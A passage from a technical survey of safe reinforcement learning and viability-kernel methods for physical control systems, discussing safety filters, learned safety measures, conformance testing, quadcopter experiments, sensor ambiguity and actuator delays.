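UPSi violated the constraints less often than XMPSC while learning, particularly on the cart-pole and the drone. The learned controllers performed about as well as those trained without a filter. Frauenknecht and colleagues think XMPSC does worse because nothing stops it from exploiting errors in the model. This is plausible, but they did not test UPSi without its trusted region, so other differences between the filters may also have contributed.

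The guarantees do not apply to these results, because the tested version leaves out several parts that the proofs need:

- The tube ignores the error of the linear approximation.
- Only the centre of the tube has to stay in the trusted region.
- The plans are fixed action sequences with no feedback.
- The solver may break a constraint in return for a large penalty.
- The terminal set is the approximate one fitted to stored states.

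The tube sizes are another departure. The drone's tube is so narrow that, under the model, it contains only 40% of outcomes. Containment therefore can't explain why the filter reduces failures in the experiments.

When the solver finds no plan, the filter continues with the previous one. Once that plan runs out, the filter applies the learner's action unchecked, because the original terminal controller may not work in the enlarged terminal set. The persistence proof relies on a working terminal controller at this step.

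Action correction also matters for learning in the drone experiments because the filter changed at least 81% of the learner's actions. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that the corrections may be small enough to keep the actions close to those the learner chose. Computing time is a more immediate obstacle because a drone cannot wait ten seconds for its next action.

### A filter trained inside a learned model

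A filter can avoid planning at every step if it learns in advance which actions to allow. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) trains such a filter, Dyna-SAuR, entirely on runs simulated by an ensemble model. Like UPSi, it treats leaving the region where the model is reliable as a failure. The filter then supervises a controller on the real task, the new data improve the model, and the process repeats.

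For each state, the filter allows only the actions on one side of a boundary in the space of actions. If the controller proposes an action on the other side, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one. For example, if the action is a single number between −1 and 1, the filter might allow only values above 0.5. When the action enters the dynamics linearly, such a boundary can exactly separate safe from unsafe actions, but other systems may need a more complicated shape.

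The filter always leaves some action available, even when failure is unavoidable, so it never warns an engineer by reporting that it has no solution. In UPSi, the lack of a plan at least shows that something has gone wrong.

During training, the filter earns 1 point for each safe step inside the trusted region and loses 100 for leaving it. It also pays a small penalty for restricting the controller, because otherwise it could learn to forbid almost everything. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected score $Q$ gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure:

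$$\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \log_{0.99}\left(\frac{1 - 0.01\,Q}{2}\right).$$

A score of 90, for example, implies an average of at least 298 steps. This bound applies to the exact score inside the model, but the algorithm has only a learned estimate of that score. An average time also gives little information about the worst case. No theorem shows that the trained filter achieves the intended finite-horizon safety.

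The Dyna-SAuR experiments used ten random seeds on a cart-pole and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six actions. Walker's motion changes suddenly when its feet strike the ground, which many methods cannot handle. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three comparison methods, and on the cart-pole it had at most one failure per seed. Its controllers performed better than the other safety methods' on the cart-pole and matched the best of them on Walker. A learner with no safety mechanism outperformed Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

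The paper also checks the trusted region directly for the first five models from one cart-pole training run. On two slices through the state space, it compares predicted and true next states at about 210,000 state-action pairs per slice. Every pair in the trusted region had an error below 0.01. This supports the assumption that the model is accurate where the filter relies on it, though only for single steps in a system with four state variables.

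Ranking UPSi and Dyna-SAuR by these results would be misleading because the tasks and comparison methods differ. Even in the cart-pole tasks, Dyna-SAuR's cart has to travel more than four times as far as UPSi's and stop close to the end of its track. The main practical difference is when the computation happens. UPSi plans for up to 26 seconds before each drone action. Dyna-SAuR takes about 7 hours on a large graphics processor to train one Walker filter, but then needs only a small calculation to correct an action.

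UPSi assumes an initial controller that already keeps the system safe. Dyna-SAuR doesn't need one, but its initial data, 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4 million for Walker, came from runs without safety constraints. The Walker data equal 100 of the later training rounds, and the failure counts exclude any failures while collecting them. For a physical robot that must not fall, an engineer would need to get these data from existing logs, a simulator or a controller that is already safe.

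## Learning safe pairs directly from trials

Nearly all the methods so far need a transition map, which the analyst either derives from equations or fits to data. A learner can skip the map and estimate directly which state-action pairs are viable. The machine tries actions, and the learner records where each one led and whether the machine failed. This approach suits machines that are hard to model, such as robots with soft parts, as long as they can survive some failures.

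### How much safe action is left

A yes-or-no label for each pair doesn't show when the edge of the kernel is near. Heim and colleagues therefore learn a *safety measure* $\Lambda(s)$, the size of the set of viable actions in state $s$. This size is a count if the actions are discrete, and a length, area or volume if they are continuous. A pair's score is the safety measure of the state it leads to, $\Lambda(T(s,a))$, and any pair with a positive score is viable.

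For the four-height spaceship in calm air, $\Lambda$ is 3 at heights 1 and 2, is 1 at height 3, and is 0 at height 4. Push and strong push at height 2 both score 3. Hold at height 2 is also viable but scores only 1, because it leads to height 3, where the pilot has only one safe action.

In the scalar system without disturbance, whose kernel is $[-5, 5]$, the viable actions at $x = 4$ run from −1 to 0.2, an interval of length 1.2. The length falls to 0.6 at $x = 4.5$ and to zero at $x = 5$. A learner that has never gone beyond 4.5 can therefore guess where the kernel's edge lies.

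Heim and colleagues also suggest keeping only the pairs that score above some chosen level, to leave room for disturbances. They say the system can then maintain that level indefinitely, which is true for the spaceship but not in general. For example, a state with three safe actions passes a test for more than two, but the system can't maintain that level if all three actions lead to a state with only one.

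### Learning the measure from crashes

After the machine tries action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, the learner updates its estimate for the pair:

$$\hat\Lambda(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the machine failed,} \\ \hat\Lambda(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat\Lambda(s')$ is the size of the set of actions in $s'$ that currently look viable. The rule gets new information only from failures and passes it back one step at a time, much as the remove-and-project procedure does.

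Suppose the learner keeps a table for the calm-air spaceship and starts by assuming that every action is safe. The first time the ship holds at height 3, it drops to height 4, where all three actions still look safe, so the pair scores 3. The ship has to crash once with each action at height 4 before the measure there falls to zero. It then has to repeat hold and push at height 3, and each repeat ends in a crash. Learning the viable pairs therefore takes at least five crashes. A learner that stored its transitions and reapplied the rule to them would need only three crashes, but the stored transitions would amount to a model.

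For a finite system, Heim and colleagues prove that the estimates for all non-viable pairs reach zero if the learner samples every pair at random indefinitely. The learner first corrects the estimates for states where every action fails immediately, then for states one step further from failure, and so on.

For the viable pairs, the learner must also start by overestimating the measure, because further sampling may never correct an underestimate. At height 3, for example, the only safe action is strong push, which keeps the ship at height 3. If the learner starts with an estimate of zero for every action there, it copies that zero back to the same pair each time the ship tries strong push.

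An optimistic learner, however, tries many actions that fail. In practice, Heim and colleagues estimate the measure with a Gaussian process and derive two sets of pairs. The optimistic set supplies the values $\hat\Lambda(s')$ for the updates. The machine chooses its actions from a smaller, cautious set, picking the one whose score is most uncertain. This version has no convergence guarantee.

They tested it in 2019 on two simulated systems, each with one state variable and one action. For the continuous spaceship, they deliberately started from a poor estimate, with most of the optimistic set outside the true viable set. After 250 samples, the estimate was close to the truth, and about 20 samples (8%) had failed. For a running model, they started near a known gait and took some settings from a simulation with a spring 20% too soft. After 500 samples, the learner had found most of the viable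 set, again with 8% failures.

Many of the running model's failures lay along one edge of the viable set, where the measure drops suddenly instead of gradually. The pairs beyond that edge are physically impossible, such as those that start underground, and the simulation counts them as failures. Heim and colleagues recommend the method only where failures are "costly but not critical".

### Errors that do not matter for one controller

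Learning every viable pair may be unnecessary. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe consider a constraint used only to correct one given controller, by replacing each action it proposes with the nearest allowed one. Their *critical set* contains the non-viable pairs, at states in the kernel, whose actions are at least as close to the controller's proposed action as the nearest viable action is.

Their theorem covers any closed constraint that includes the nearest viable actions. Such a constraint gives the same corrected actions as the full viable set, everywhere in the kernel, if and only if it contains no pair from the critical set. Since the constraint allows the nearest viable action, the corrected action is at least as close to the proposal as that action is, so it is either viable or critical. It must be viable if the constraint allows no critical pairs, but if the constraint allows one, the corrected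 action may be critical.

In the scalar system without disturbance, suppose the controller proposes $u = -0.5$ at $x = 4.8$. The viable actions run from −1 to −0.76, so the nearest is −0.76, which is 0.26 away. The constraint must allow −0.76 and exclude every action above it up to −0.24. It could exclude all the other viable actions and allow every action from 0 to 1, all of which are fatal, without changing the result.

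But if a new controller proposes $u = 0.5$, the same constraint permits it. The critical set depends on the controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller must relearn the constraint or check that the old one still works. By contrast, a control constraint contains only viable pairs, so it never permits a fatal action, whatever the controller proposes.

The theorem also suggests that the machine needs no separate exploration to discover that the learner's constraint still allows critical pairs, because following the corrected controller will lead it to try some of them. But it discovers these errors by leaving the kernel. If it has wrongly excluded the best viable action, it never tries that action and has to infer the error from similar pairs.

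Massiani, Heim and Trimpe tested this on the continuous spaceship, using the learner of Heim and colleagues and a controller that sets the thrust by a linear rule. In 20 runs of at most ten steps, the learner collected 196 samples with four failures. It underestimated the viable set by 43%, but the corrected actions differed from the best viable ones by only 2% of the action range on average and 10% at most. The corrected controller was safe when started from nearly any state in the kernel.

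With a controller that picked actions at random instead, every non-viable pair in the kernel became critical. The learner then had to recover the whole viable set, and after 197 samples it underestimated the set by 9%. The saving in the first test therefore came from having a predictable controller.

### When one action has several outcomes

Both methods assume a point-valued map, so a single trial shows exactly where a pair leads. Under a set-valued map $F$, a trial shows only one member of $F(s,a)$. A pair is viable only if every member lies in the robust kernel, so a single trial can rule a pair out but cannot certify it.

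The update rule does not account for this asymmetry. With gusts, push at height 2 may leave the ship where it is or drop it to height 3, where no action is safe. Once the learner has scored every action at height 3 as zero, a gusty trial sets the score for push at height 2 to zero. But the next calm trial raises it again, because the ship stays at height 2, where strong push still looks safe. A learner that fits an average has a similar problem. If a pair scores 0 in 1% of trials and 3 in the rest, its average is 2.97, which looks very safe.

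For a finite table, keeping the lowest score solves this:

$$\hat\Lambda(s,a) \leftarrow \min\{\hat\Lambda(s,a),\ \hat\Lambda(s')\},$$

with $\hat\Lambda(s') = 0$ after a failure. From an optimistic start, the estimates never fall below the true values for the robust kernel. They reach those values if every possible outcome of every pair keeps occurring.

If a bad outcome for a single pair has a 1% chance in each independent trial, the chance of missing it in all $n$ trials is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. For an outcome with a 0.1% chance, it takes 2,995 trials. Testing all 640,000 pairs on the grid that Heim and Spröwitz used for their running robots would take many more. To detect 1% outcomes with 95% confidence in all the results together, an analyst would need about 1,630 trials per pair, or about a billion in total.

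Even 299 clean trials of a pair support only the claim that the bad outcome has a probability below about 1%. This does not show that the pair is safe, because small risks add up when a controller takes them at every step.

These calculations also require the bad outcome to have a fixed probability, which a set-valued map does not. The other aircraft in a collision problem may never turn toward us during testing and then do so in service, and summer trials provide little evidence about winter winds. No number of successful trials rules out such outcomes, so the learner needs outside knowledge, such as the disturbance bounds used earlier to build sets from data.

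The critical-set theorem still holds for set-valued transition maps if the pairs of the robust kernel replace the viable pairs, because the proof compares sets of pairs and never uses the transition map. The exploration argument is weaker, because a controller may use a critical pair with a 1% chance of a bad outcome about 100 times before the learner observes that outcome.

### Penalising failure

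In reinforcement learning, engineers often discourage failure by subtracting a penalty $p$ from the reward when it occurs. The learner then estimates a single value function for both the task and safety. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues ask how large the penalty must be. They call a value function *safe* if every controller that is optimal for it avoids failure from every state in the kernel and collects as much reward as any safe controller can.

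They prove that a finite penalty is enough if there is a longest time $T$ for which a controller can delay failure after leaving the kernel. Larger penalties also work. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, their formula implies that it is enough for the penalty to exceed

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left(\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right).$$

The first term in brackets is the most reward the controller could collect before failing, and the second covers the reward for the step that leaves the kernel. Dividing by $\gamma^T$ makes up for discounting, which shrinks the penalty when failure is many steps away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 23 is enough for $T = 10$, but $T = 50$ requires about 2,150. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 lowers the penalty needed for $T = 50$ to about 68.

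The reward also affects how large the penalty must be. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When it earns a reward only at its target equilibrium, any positive penalty works. When it earns a reward of 1 for being near the target position at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect rewards while moving too fast to be saved.

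The longest time $T$ does not always exist. The continuous spaceship can delay its crash for as long as we like if it starts close enough to its balance point, so the theorem gives no finite penalty for it. Very large penalties also make learning harder in practice.

Penalties cannot reliably enforce a small permitted risk either. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, a fatal one gives 1 before any penalty, and the designer wants the controller to choose the fatal action at most 10% of the time. The best controller always chooses the fatal action if the penalty is below some critical value, and never does if the penalty is above it. At exactly that value, all mixtures of the two actions are equally good, so the objective does not favor choosing the fatal action 10% of the time.

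The proofs cover only deterministic systems. Massiani and colleagues expect them to extend to robust kernels, but when outcomes are random, the penalty needed grows as failure becomes less likely. If an unsafe action earns 1 more than a safe one and has a 1% chance of immediate failure, the penalty has to exceed 100 to make the unsafe action unattractive. If the chance of failure could be arbitrarily small, no single penalty would be enough. The analysis also no longer holds when a neural network represents the value function, because changing the values outside the kernel can then change those inside.

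### A Bellman operator that allows for every disturbance

A *Bellman operator* is a rule that recomputes the value of each action from the values of the states it leads to. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) presents one that combines the task with safety against disturbances. The theory concerns *kernel-preserving* actions, which keep the next state in the robust kernel with probability one under every disturbance. In a finite system, these actions, paired with their states, are the viable pairs under a set-valued map.

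The method learns two values for each combination of state $s$, action $a$ and disturbance $w$. The safety value $Y$ judges the current controller by its safety margin $\ell$, and the joint value $J$ guides the choice of actions:

$$Y = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}[Y']\},$$

$$J = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, \ell(s)\} + \gamma \min\{r + \mathbb{E}[V(s')],\ Y\}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $Y'$ is the safety value at the next step, and $V(s')$ is the joint value of the best action in $s'$ against the worst disturbance. The last minimum caps the task value at the safety value. If a controller could earn 50 but its safety value is 3, earning more does not help until it becomes safer.

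The two values depend on each other. A small change in $J$ can make the controller switch to another action, and $Y$ then changes abruptly. Rao and colleagues therefore update $Y$ much faster than $J$. Because the controller could choose either action in a tie, they describe the long-run behavior of the estimates with a differential inclusion, whose set-valued map represents the learning process rather than the machine.

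They prove that learning converges to the best task performance available to a controller that uses only kernel-preserving actions, under several conditions:

- The numbers of states, actions and disturbances are finite. The main analysis updates every combination at every iteration.
- The estimates end up close to a set in which kernel-preserving actions have non-negative values and all other actions have clearly negative values against some disturbance.
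- For each unsafe action in the kernel, there is a disturbance under which the safety value is below zero by at least a fixed amount.
- The safety margin is scaled up enough that the cap does not interfere with safe behavior.

The second condition means that the theorem does not guarantee success from an arbitrary starting state. The third is also demanding, because $Y$ uses an average over random outcomes. Suppose the margin is 1 in safe states and −1 after failure, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If an action fails immediately with probability 1% and otherwise leads to a state with a safety value of 1, its own safety value is 0.98, which is far from negative even though the action is not kernel-preserving. Slow failures can also have positive values. If an action leads to certain failure after $n$ steps, its safety value is $1 - 2 \times 0.99^n$, which is positive from $n = 69$ onward.

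An analyst can avoid the first problem by modelling the rare event as a disturbance, so that the learner considers it separately instead of averaging over it. The analyst must know about the event in advance, and the learner must see each disturbance often enough. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but not outdoors, where the analyst cannot produce gusts on demand. Rao and colleagues do not claim safety during training.

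For larger systems, neural networks replace the tables, and the controller trains against an opponent that chooses the disturbances. This version, JointSAC, was tested on 11 simulated tasks, mostly walking and running robots, with five training seeds and 300 test runs per seed. Its average cost from safety violations rounded to 0.00 on seven tasks and was at most 0.03 on the others. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, an average of 0.03 means about 45 violations in 1,500 runs.

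JointSAC also earned the highest reward on six tasks. On most of the others, the method that earned more also violated the constraints more often. A separately trained safety filter also had zero cost on seven tasks, but it earned less than JointSAC on every task except balancing a pendulum. Its cost was clearly higher than JointSAC's only on two walking tasks with a speed limit, where it averaged 0.35 and 0.21. So on most tasks, learning safety and performance together, rather than separately, mainly improved performance.

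The convergence theorem does not cover these results, because neural networks only approximate the values and the experimenters tuned the margin's scale by trial and error. The opponent was also a trained network, and a stronger one might have found failures that it missed.

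## Checking the assumptions

A proof that a controller keeps a machine safe repeats the same argument at every step. The machine is in the robust kernel, so it has a viable action. The controller chooses that action, and the machine carries it out. The next state lies in $F(s,a)$, which is contained in the kernel, so the argument applies again at the next step. Since the kernel contains no failure states, the machine never fails.

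Even if the mathematics is correct, these statements may be false of a particular machine. The machine may start outside the kernel, its sensors may not show which state it is in, and a motor may deliver less than the controller commands. The next state may lie outside $F(s,a)$, or the failure set may leave out a way to fail. The argument also does not cover what happens between steps, and it holds only if the machine still behaves as it did when the analyst built $F$.

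A reviewer can settle some questions on paper, such as whether the final set passes one exact round of the cautious test and, if the computation relies on a limit, whether $F$ meets the semicontinuity condition. The reviewer should also check that the tested software is the version the proof describes, which it was not for UPSi. The other assumptions need evidence from the machine.

### Containment and conformance testing

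The argument assumes containment, meaning that the next state lies in $F(s,a)$. The direct test is to check whether the next state in each recorded transition lies in the set predicted for that transition's state and action.

Suppose the disturbance in the scalar system $x' = 1.2x + u + w$ can reach 0.25, but the analyst assumed a limit of 0.2. The true kernel has half-width 3.75 instead of 4, so disturbances can force a failure from $x = 3.9$, which the analyst considers safe. The mistake may be detectable long before such a failure, because a disturbance of 0.25 exceeds the assumed limit even at $x = 0$, where it does no harm. An engineer who records only failures and near misses would miss this evidence.

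*Conformance testing* checks whether measured behavior stays inside the model's reachable sets over whole runs. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as *reachset-conformant* if, for every permitted starting state and input sequence, its reachable set at each step contains every output the machine could produce. Any safety property proved for such a model also holds for the machine. But engineers can check conformance on only a finite number of recorded runs.

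A single run outside the sets shows that the model or the measurement is wrong, but a run inside them is only evidence for the model, because the machine might behave differently under disturbances and inputs that the run did not test.

A run can stay inside the reachable sets even when a disturbance exceeds the limit. From a known starting state and with a fixed sequence of actions, the scalar model's reachable set has half-width $1.2^5 - 1 = 1.49$ after five steps. If there is no disturbance for four steps and then one of 0.5, the state ends well inside this set, although the disturbance is more than twice the limit. A kernel depends on the one-step sets, so a claim about a kernel needs the one-step test wherever sensors can measure the state.

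Lützow and colleagues also use the conformance requirement to build models. They start with ordinary equations, add uncertain terms, and use a linear program to choose limits on those terms. The program makes the reachable sets as small as possible while keeping every recorded run inside them. If it fits $p$ limits to $m$ runs, the probability that a new run stays inside is, on average over the possible test data, at least

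$$1 - \frac{p}{m+1}.$$

This requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, as in conformal prediction.

The researchers' case study is a test bench for a car's front brake. In each of eight tests, they applied the brake at a speed equivalent to 100 km/h, with a constant commanded pressure of 54 bar, and recorded the first 1.5 seconds. The tests differed in temperature and in whether the disk was dry, wet or corroded. A model with six uncertain terms, fitted to six of the tests, also enclosed the measurements from the other two.

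For six limits and six runs, however, the formula guarantees a probability of only 1/7. Even that is too high, because the method calls for separate data to fit the basic equations, and the experiment reused the same six runs. A guarantee of 95% would take 119 runs. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests only demonstrate the workflow, and that a useful guarantee would need many more tests with varied inputs. All eight tests used the same pressure command, so they provide no evidence about what happens when a driver pumps the pedal.

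### Combining component models

Testing a complete machine hundreds of times may be impractical, and some components exist long before the whole does. Lützow and colleagues prove that engineers can combine conformant models of components into a conformant model of the system. The components may be connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, under these conditions:

- Each component model is conformant for every input that the component could receive in the system.
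- The model of each connection covers everything that could happen to the signal on the way, such as transmission errors.
- In a feedback loop, the input at each step depends only on outputs from earlier steps.

The proof takes the components in the order that signals pass through them. The first component's real output lies in its predicted set, so the second component's real input is among those its model covers, and the same argument applies to each later component. In a feedback loop, the argument proceeds one time step at a time, which is why the feedback must be delayed.

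The proof uses a separate set of possible outputs for each time and drops any link between outputs at different times. An engineer who joins the components' equations keeps the links in those equations, and the joined model can then miss real behavior. Suppose a component sends a number between −1 and 1 and then repeats it, while its model sends a number in the same range and then its negative. The model is conformant because both it and the component can produce anything from −1 to 1 at each time. If the next component adds the two numbers, the real total can be anything from −2 to 2, but the joined equations always give zero. The brake model avoids this problem because the torque at each moment depends only on the pressure at that moment.

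The brake was modeled with two components. The first, a neural network with 16 hidden neurons, predicted pressure from the command and was trained as though the hydraulic unit were a supplier's product with unknown internal workings. The second predicted torque from pressure. The combined model predicted torque directly from the command, but its sets were wider than those of the torque model alone and those of the model fitted to the whole brake.

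The components' miss probabilities add up, so if each component has $m$ test runs, the same formula applies to the combined model, with $p$ as the total number of fitted limits. The torque model has three limits and eight runs, which gives a guarantee of 2/3. The pressure model has 18 limits, so the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The combined model has 21 limits and no guarantee either. A 95% guarantee for the combined model would take 419 runs per component.

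Each component's test runs must also be exchangeable with its runs in the complete system. If a supplier tests a hydraulic unit with smooth commands and the car's controller sends abrupt ones, the guarantee does not apply.

### Validity throughout the region visited

Containment must hold wherever the controller takes the machine, which may include regions with little data. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) is an early full treatment of this problem. It combines a known model with an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. A Gaussian process, fitted to the differences between measured and predicted motion, gives a 95% interval for the disturbance at each state.

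A Hamilton-Jacobi computation then assumes that the disturbance always takes the worst value in those intervals. It produces a value function $V$, the worst-case safety margin under the best control. A learning controller may apply any action while $V$ is positive, and a safe controller takes over when $V$ reaches zero.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if the intervals are right at every state where $V$ equals some number $\alpha$ and the safe controller acts there, even if the intervals are wrong elsewhere. These states form a boundary, and because the machine moves continuously, it cannot go from above $\alpha$ to below $\alpha$ without crossing it. Any $\alpha$ between zero and the current value will do. In a model that moves in steps, the state can jump over the boundary, so the intervals must be right at every state from which one step could leave the safe set.

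It is hard to find out whether such a boundary exists. New measurements change the Gaussian process's estimate, and therefore the probability that the true disturbance lies in the intervals used for the safety analysis. Ideally, the software would compute the probability that the intervals contain the true disturbance everywhere along some boundary, and switch to the safe controller if this probability became too low. But the numerical methods available could handle only about 25 points at a time.

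The flight tests therefore used a check that needs less computation because it considers only the interval at the current state. If the probability that this interval is right falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over until the probability recovers. The theory then guarantees only that the safe controller will keep $V$ from falling at that moment, with at least that probability.

*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues, 2014) used a stricter response. Its software measured how close the observed disturbance came to the edge of its interval. If the disturbance came too close, the software raised the lowest permitted value of $V$ to the current value and kept it there until it had fitted a new model. Until then, the learner could not return to states with a lower $V$, whereas the 2017 rule lets it return once confidence recovers.

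Both responses rely on a safe controller computed from the model that has just failed the check. The retreat can therefore fail if the model is also wrong about the dynamics along the retreat path.

### The quadcopter tests

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on real quadcopters, controlling only the height. The failure set was the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

The first test did not use the online check. The learning controller started with all its settings at zero, so the quadcopter immediately began to fall. The safe controller, which allowed for unknown accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s², stopped the fall with full thrust. It intervened repeatedly until, after about 40 seconds, the learning controller managed to climb. By 60 seconds the quadcopter was roughly following its target path.

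The second test used the check and also refitted the intervals during flight. After 10 seconds of data, the new intervals were too narrow in places, which made the computed safe set too large. The measured disturbances soon came close to the edges of their intervals, and the check kept the quadcopter away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the software computed a smaller safe set, still larger than the original, and the learner resumed following its path.

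The third test used a lighter quadcopter and fixed intervals of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan whose effect was strongest near the floor. With the check, the quadcopter detected the mismatch with the model and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight, but it hit the floor repeatedly without the check.

The fan blew mainly sideways, but the quadcopter had to work harder to hold its position, which affected its vertical motion. The safety model contained only height and vertical speed, so the effect appeared as an unexplained vertical force. The published comparison shows one flight with the check and one without. This demonstrates how the check works, but two flights are too few to estimate how often it would fail. If the fan had started at full strength while the quadcopter was close to the floor, the quadcopter would have had less time to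 react.

### The failure set and the starting state

A safety proof covers only the failures that the designer included. In the quadcopter analysis, a flight would still count as safe if the vehicle hit a side wall. An incomplete failure set becomes apparent when the machine has an accident or near miss in a state classified as safe. Reviewers can look for omissions earlier by comparing the failure set with incident reports from similar machines.

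A robot in an unfamiliar building also has to discover obstacles as it moves. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, states that such a robot must never be in a state from which it can no longer avoid an obstacle it has not yet detected. Whether the robot meets this condition depends on its sensors and speed.

A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s and 4 metres to stop from 4 m/s. A sensor with a range of 3 metres is therefore enough at the lower speed, even with a small allowance for reaction time, but not at the higher one. The range on the data sheet can also be misleading, because an obstacle behind a corner may only come into view at a much shorter distance.

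Each new obstacle map also changes the kernel, so the safety argument must restart from a state inside the new kernel. Derajić points out that being able to avoid each obstacle separately is not enough. The robot may have to swerve left to avoid a known obstacle and right to avoid a new one. The software must therefore check at every update that the current state is in the new kernel, or keep enough margin beforehand.

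The same check is needed at start-up, after a person hands over control, and after retraining that enlarges $F$. If the sensors don't determine the state exactly, every state that fits the measurements must lie in the kernel. A machine that fails the check at start-up can stay switched off. If it fails while moving, no action is guaranteed to keep it safe, so the designer needs to choose a fallback in advance, such as maximum braking.

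### What a learned safety function keeps

Solving a Hamilton-Jacobi problem for every new map takes too long, so Derajić trains neural networks to approximate the value functions. If the dynamics, obstacles and other modelling assumptions are right, the exact value function is guaranteed to identify every state from which failure is unavoidable, but the networks' approximations don't have this guarantee.

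It does keep one useful property. The exact value can never exceed the robot's current distance from the nearest obstacle, because it is the smallest distance over the whole run. Derajić therefore computes the current distance $\ell(s)$ directly and has the network learn only a correction $r(s)$ that cannot be negative:

$$\hat V(s) = \ell(s) - r(s), \qquad r(s) \ge 0.$$

However badly the network approximates the correction, it can never classify a state inside a known obstacle as safe.

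It can still classify a state as safe when failure is unavoidable. The race car from earlier is half a metre from a wall and needs 0.9 metres to avoid it. The correction has to exceed 0.5 to make the value negative. If the network returns 0.3, the value is 0.2 and the state is classified as safe.

Some safety filters also use the slope of the value function to choose actions, and accurate values do not guarantee accurate slopes. A planner that uses the learned set as its terminal set is not guaranteed to keep finding plans, because the robot may be unable to stay in that set. Derajić treats collision avoidance in simulations and robot tests as support for the methods, separate from their guarantees.

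To certify safety, we would have to prove that the learned safe set lies inside the exact one. If we knew that the network's error never exceeded $\varepsilon$, we could subtract $\varepsilon$ from its output and exclude every doomed state. We would still have to show that the controller, using the learned function, can keep the robot safe starting from any remaining state, and that the exact function was computed for the right model.

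### States that look alike

The definition of the kernel lets the controller choose a different action in every state, but the controller can do this only if it can tell the states apart. Suppose the sensor in the scalar system reports $|x|$ but not the sign of $x$. It then gives the same reading at $x = 4$ and $x = -4$, although with disturbances of up to 0.2 the only viable action is $-1$ at $x = 4$ and $+1$ at $x = -4$.

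Both states have a viable action, so both lie in the projection of the viable pairs onto the state space. But the sensor reads 4 in both, so a controller that acts on the reading must choose the same action in both. If it chooses $-1$ and the state is $-4$, the next state lies between $-6$ and $-5.6$, from which disturbances can force a failure. No other action is safe in both states.

States that produce the same sensor reading may have no viable action in common. The kernel calculation cannot reveal this problem because it does not include the sensor, and neither can a simulation that gives the controller the full state. A reviewer should ask whether the system has such states and whether the tests used the real sensor software.

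Past readings can help if the controller uses them early enough. If the reading is 1, the controller can apply $u = 0.5$. The next reading will be between 1.5 and 1.9 if $x$ was 1, and between 0.5 and 0.9 if $x$ was −1, so it reveals the sign of $x$. At a reading of 4, it is too late for this test. A full analysis replaces the state with the set of all states that fit the readings so far, and requires an action that is safe for every state in the set.

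Ordinary sensor noise may cause no loss. If the sensor reports $x$ to within 0.1, the controller can multiply the reading by −0.5 and clip the result to $[-1,1]$. This still keeps the system in $[-4,4]$, because all the states consistent with a reading near the edge need the same push.

### Actions and the time between steps

The safety argument depends on the action the machine actually takes, which can differ from the one the controller commanded. If a worn motor in the scalar system delivers at most 0.95 instead of 1, the kernel's half-width falls from 4 to 3.75. Comparing commanded and measured actions would show the loss, but only when the controller commands full power. If that happens only in emergencies, engineers need to schedule a full-power test.

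Delay can do more damage. The brake's hydraulic unit, for example, took 0.14 seconds to respond, or about nine control steps. In the scalar system, suppose each action takes effect one step late, and let $v$ be the action already on its way. The expected next state is $z = 1.2x + v$, and after the controller chooses $u$, the next expected state is

$$z' = 1.2z + u + 1.2w.$$

The effective disturbance limit is now 0.24, so $z$ must stay within $5(1 - 0.24) = 3.8$ of zero. If $v = 0$, this requires $|x| \le 3.17$. An analyst who ignored the delay would wrongly call $x = 3.5$ safe.

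A proof in discrete steps also leaves the time between them unchecked. If software checks the race car's position every 0.1 seconds and the car's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, the car travels at most 15 cm between checks, so it is always within 7.5 cm of a checked position. Enlarging the obstacles by 7.5 cm accounts for this movement. If the computer misses an update, the time between checks doubles and so does the margin needed, so the log should include the actual time of each update.

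The switching rule of Fisac and colleagues has a similar gap when it runs on a digital computer. The safe controller should take over as soon as $V$ reaches zero, but the computer detects this only at its next update. It therefore has to switch while $V$ is still above zero, by a margin equal to the most that $V$ can fall between updates.

### Deviations that stay constant and systems that change

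A set-valued map lets the disturbance take a new value at every step, but some deviations hardly change from step to step. Suppose $w$ in the scalar system is constant, with size 0.2 but unknown sign. The states that are safe for both signs form the interval $[-4, 4]$, the same interval as when the disturbance can change at every step.

Once the controller knows that $w = +0.2$, the limits are no longer symmetric. At the upper edge the disturbance still pushes outward, so the limit remains 4. At the lower edge $x = -d$, the disturbance helps the controller:

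$$-1.2d + 1 + 0.2 \ge -d, \quad\text{so}\quad d \le 6.$$

The safe interval is now $[-6, 4]$. If the controller can measure $x$ exactly, it can calculate $w$ after one step. Treating $w$ as free to change would still be safe, but would needlessly forbid the states from −6 to −4, a fifth of the safe interval.

Using the larger interval is dangerous if $w$ can change after all. At $x = -5$, the system is safe while $w = +0.2$. If $w$ switches to −0.2 and stays there, the state moves to −5.2, then −5.44, and the system eventually fails, even with full correction.

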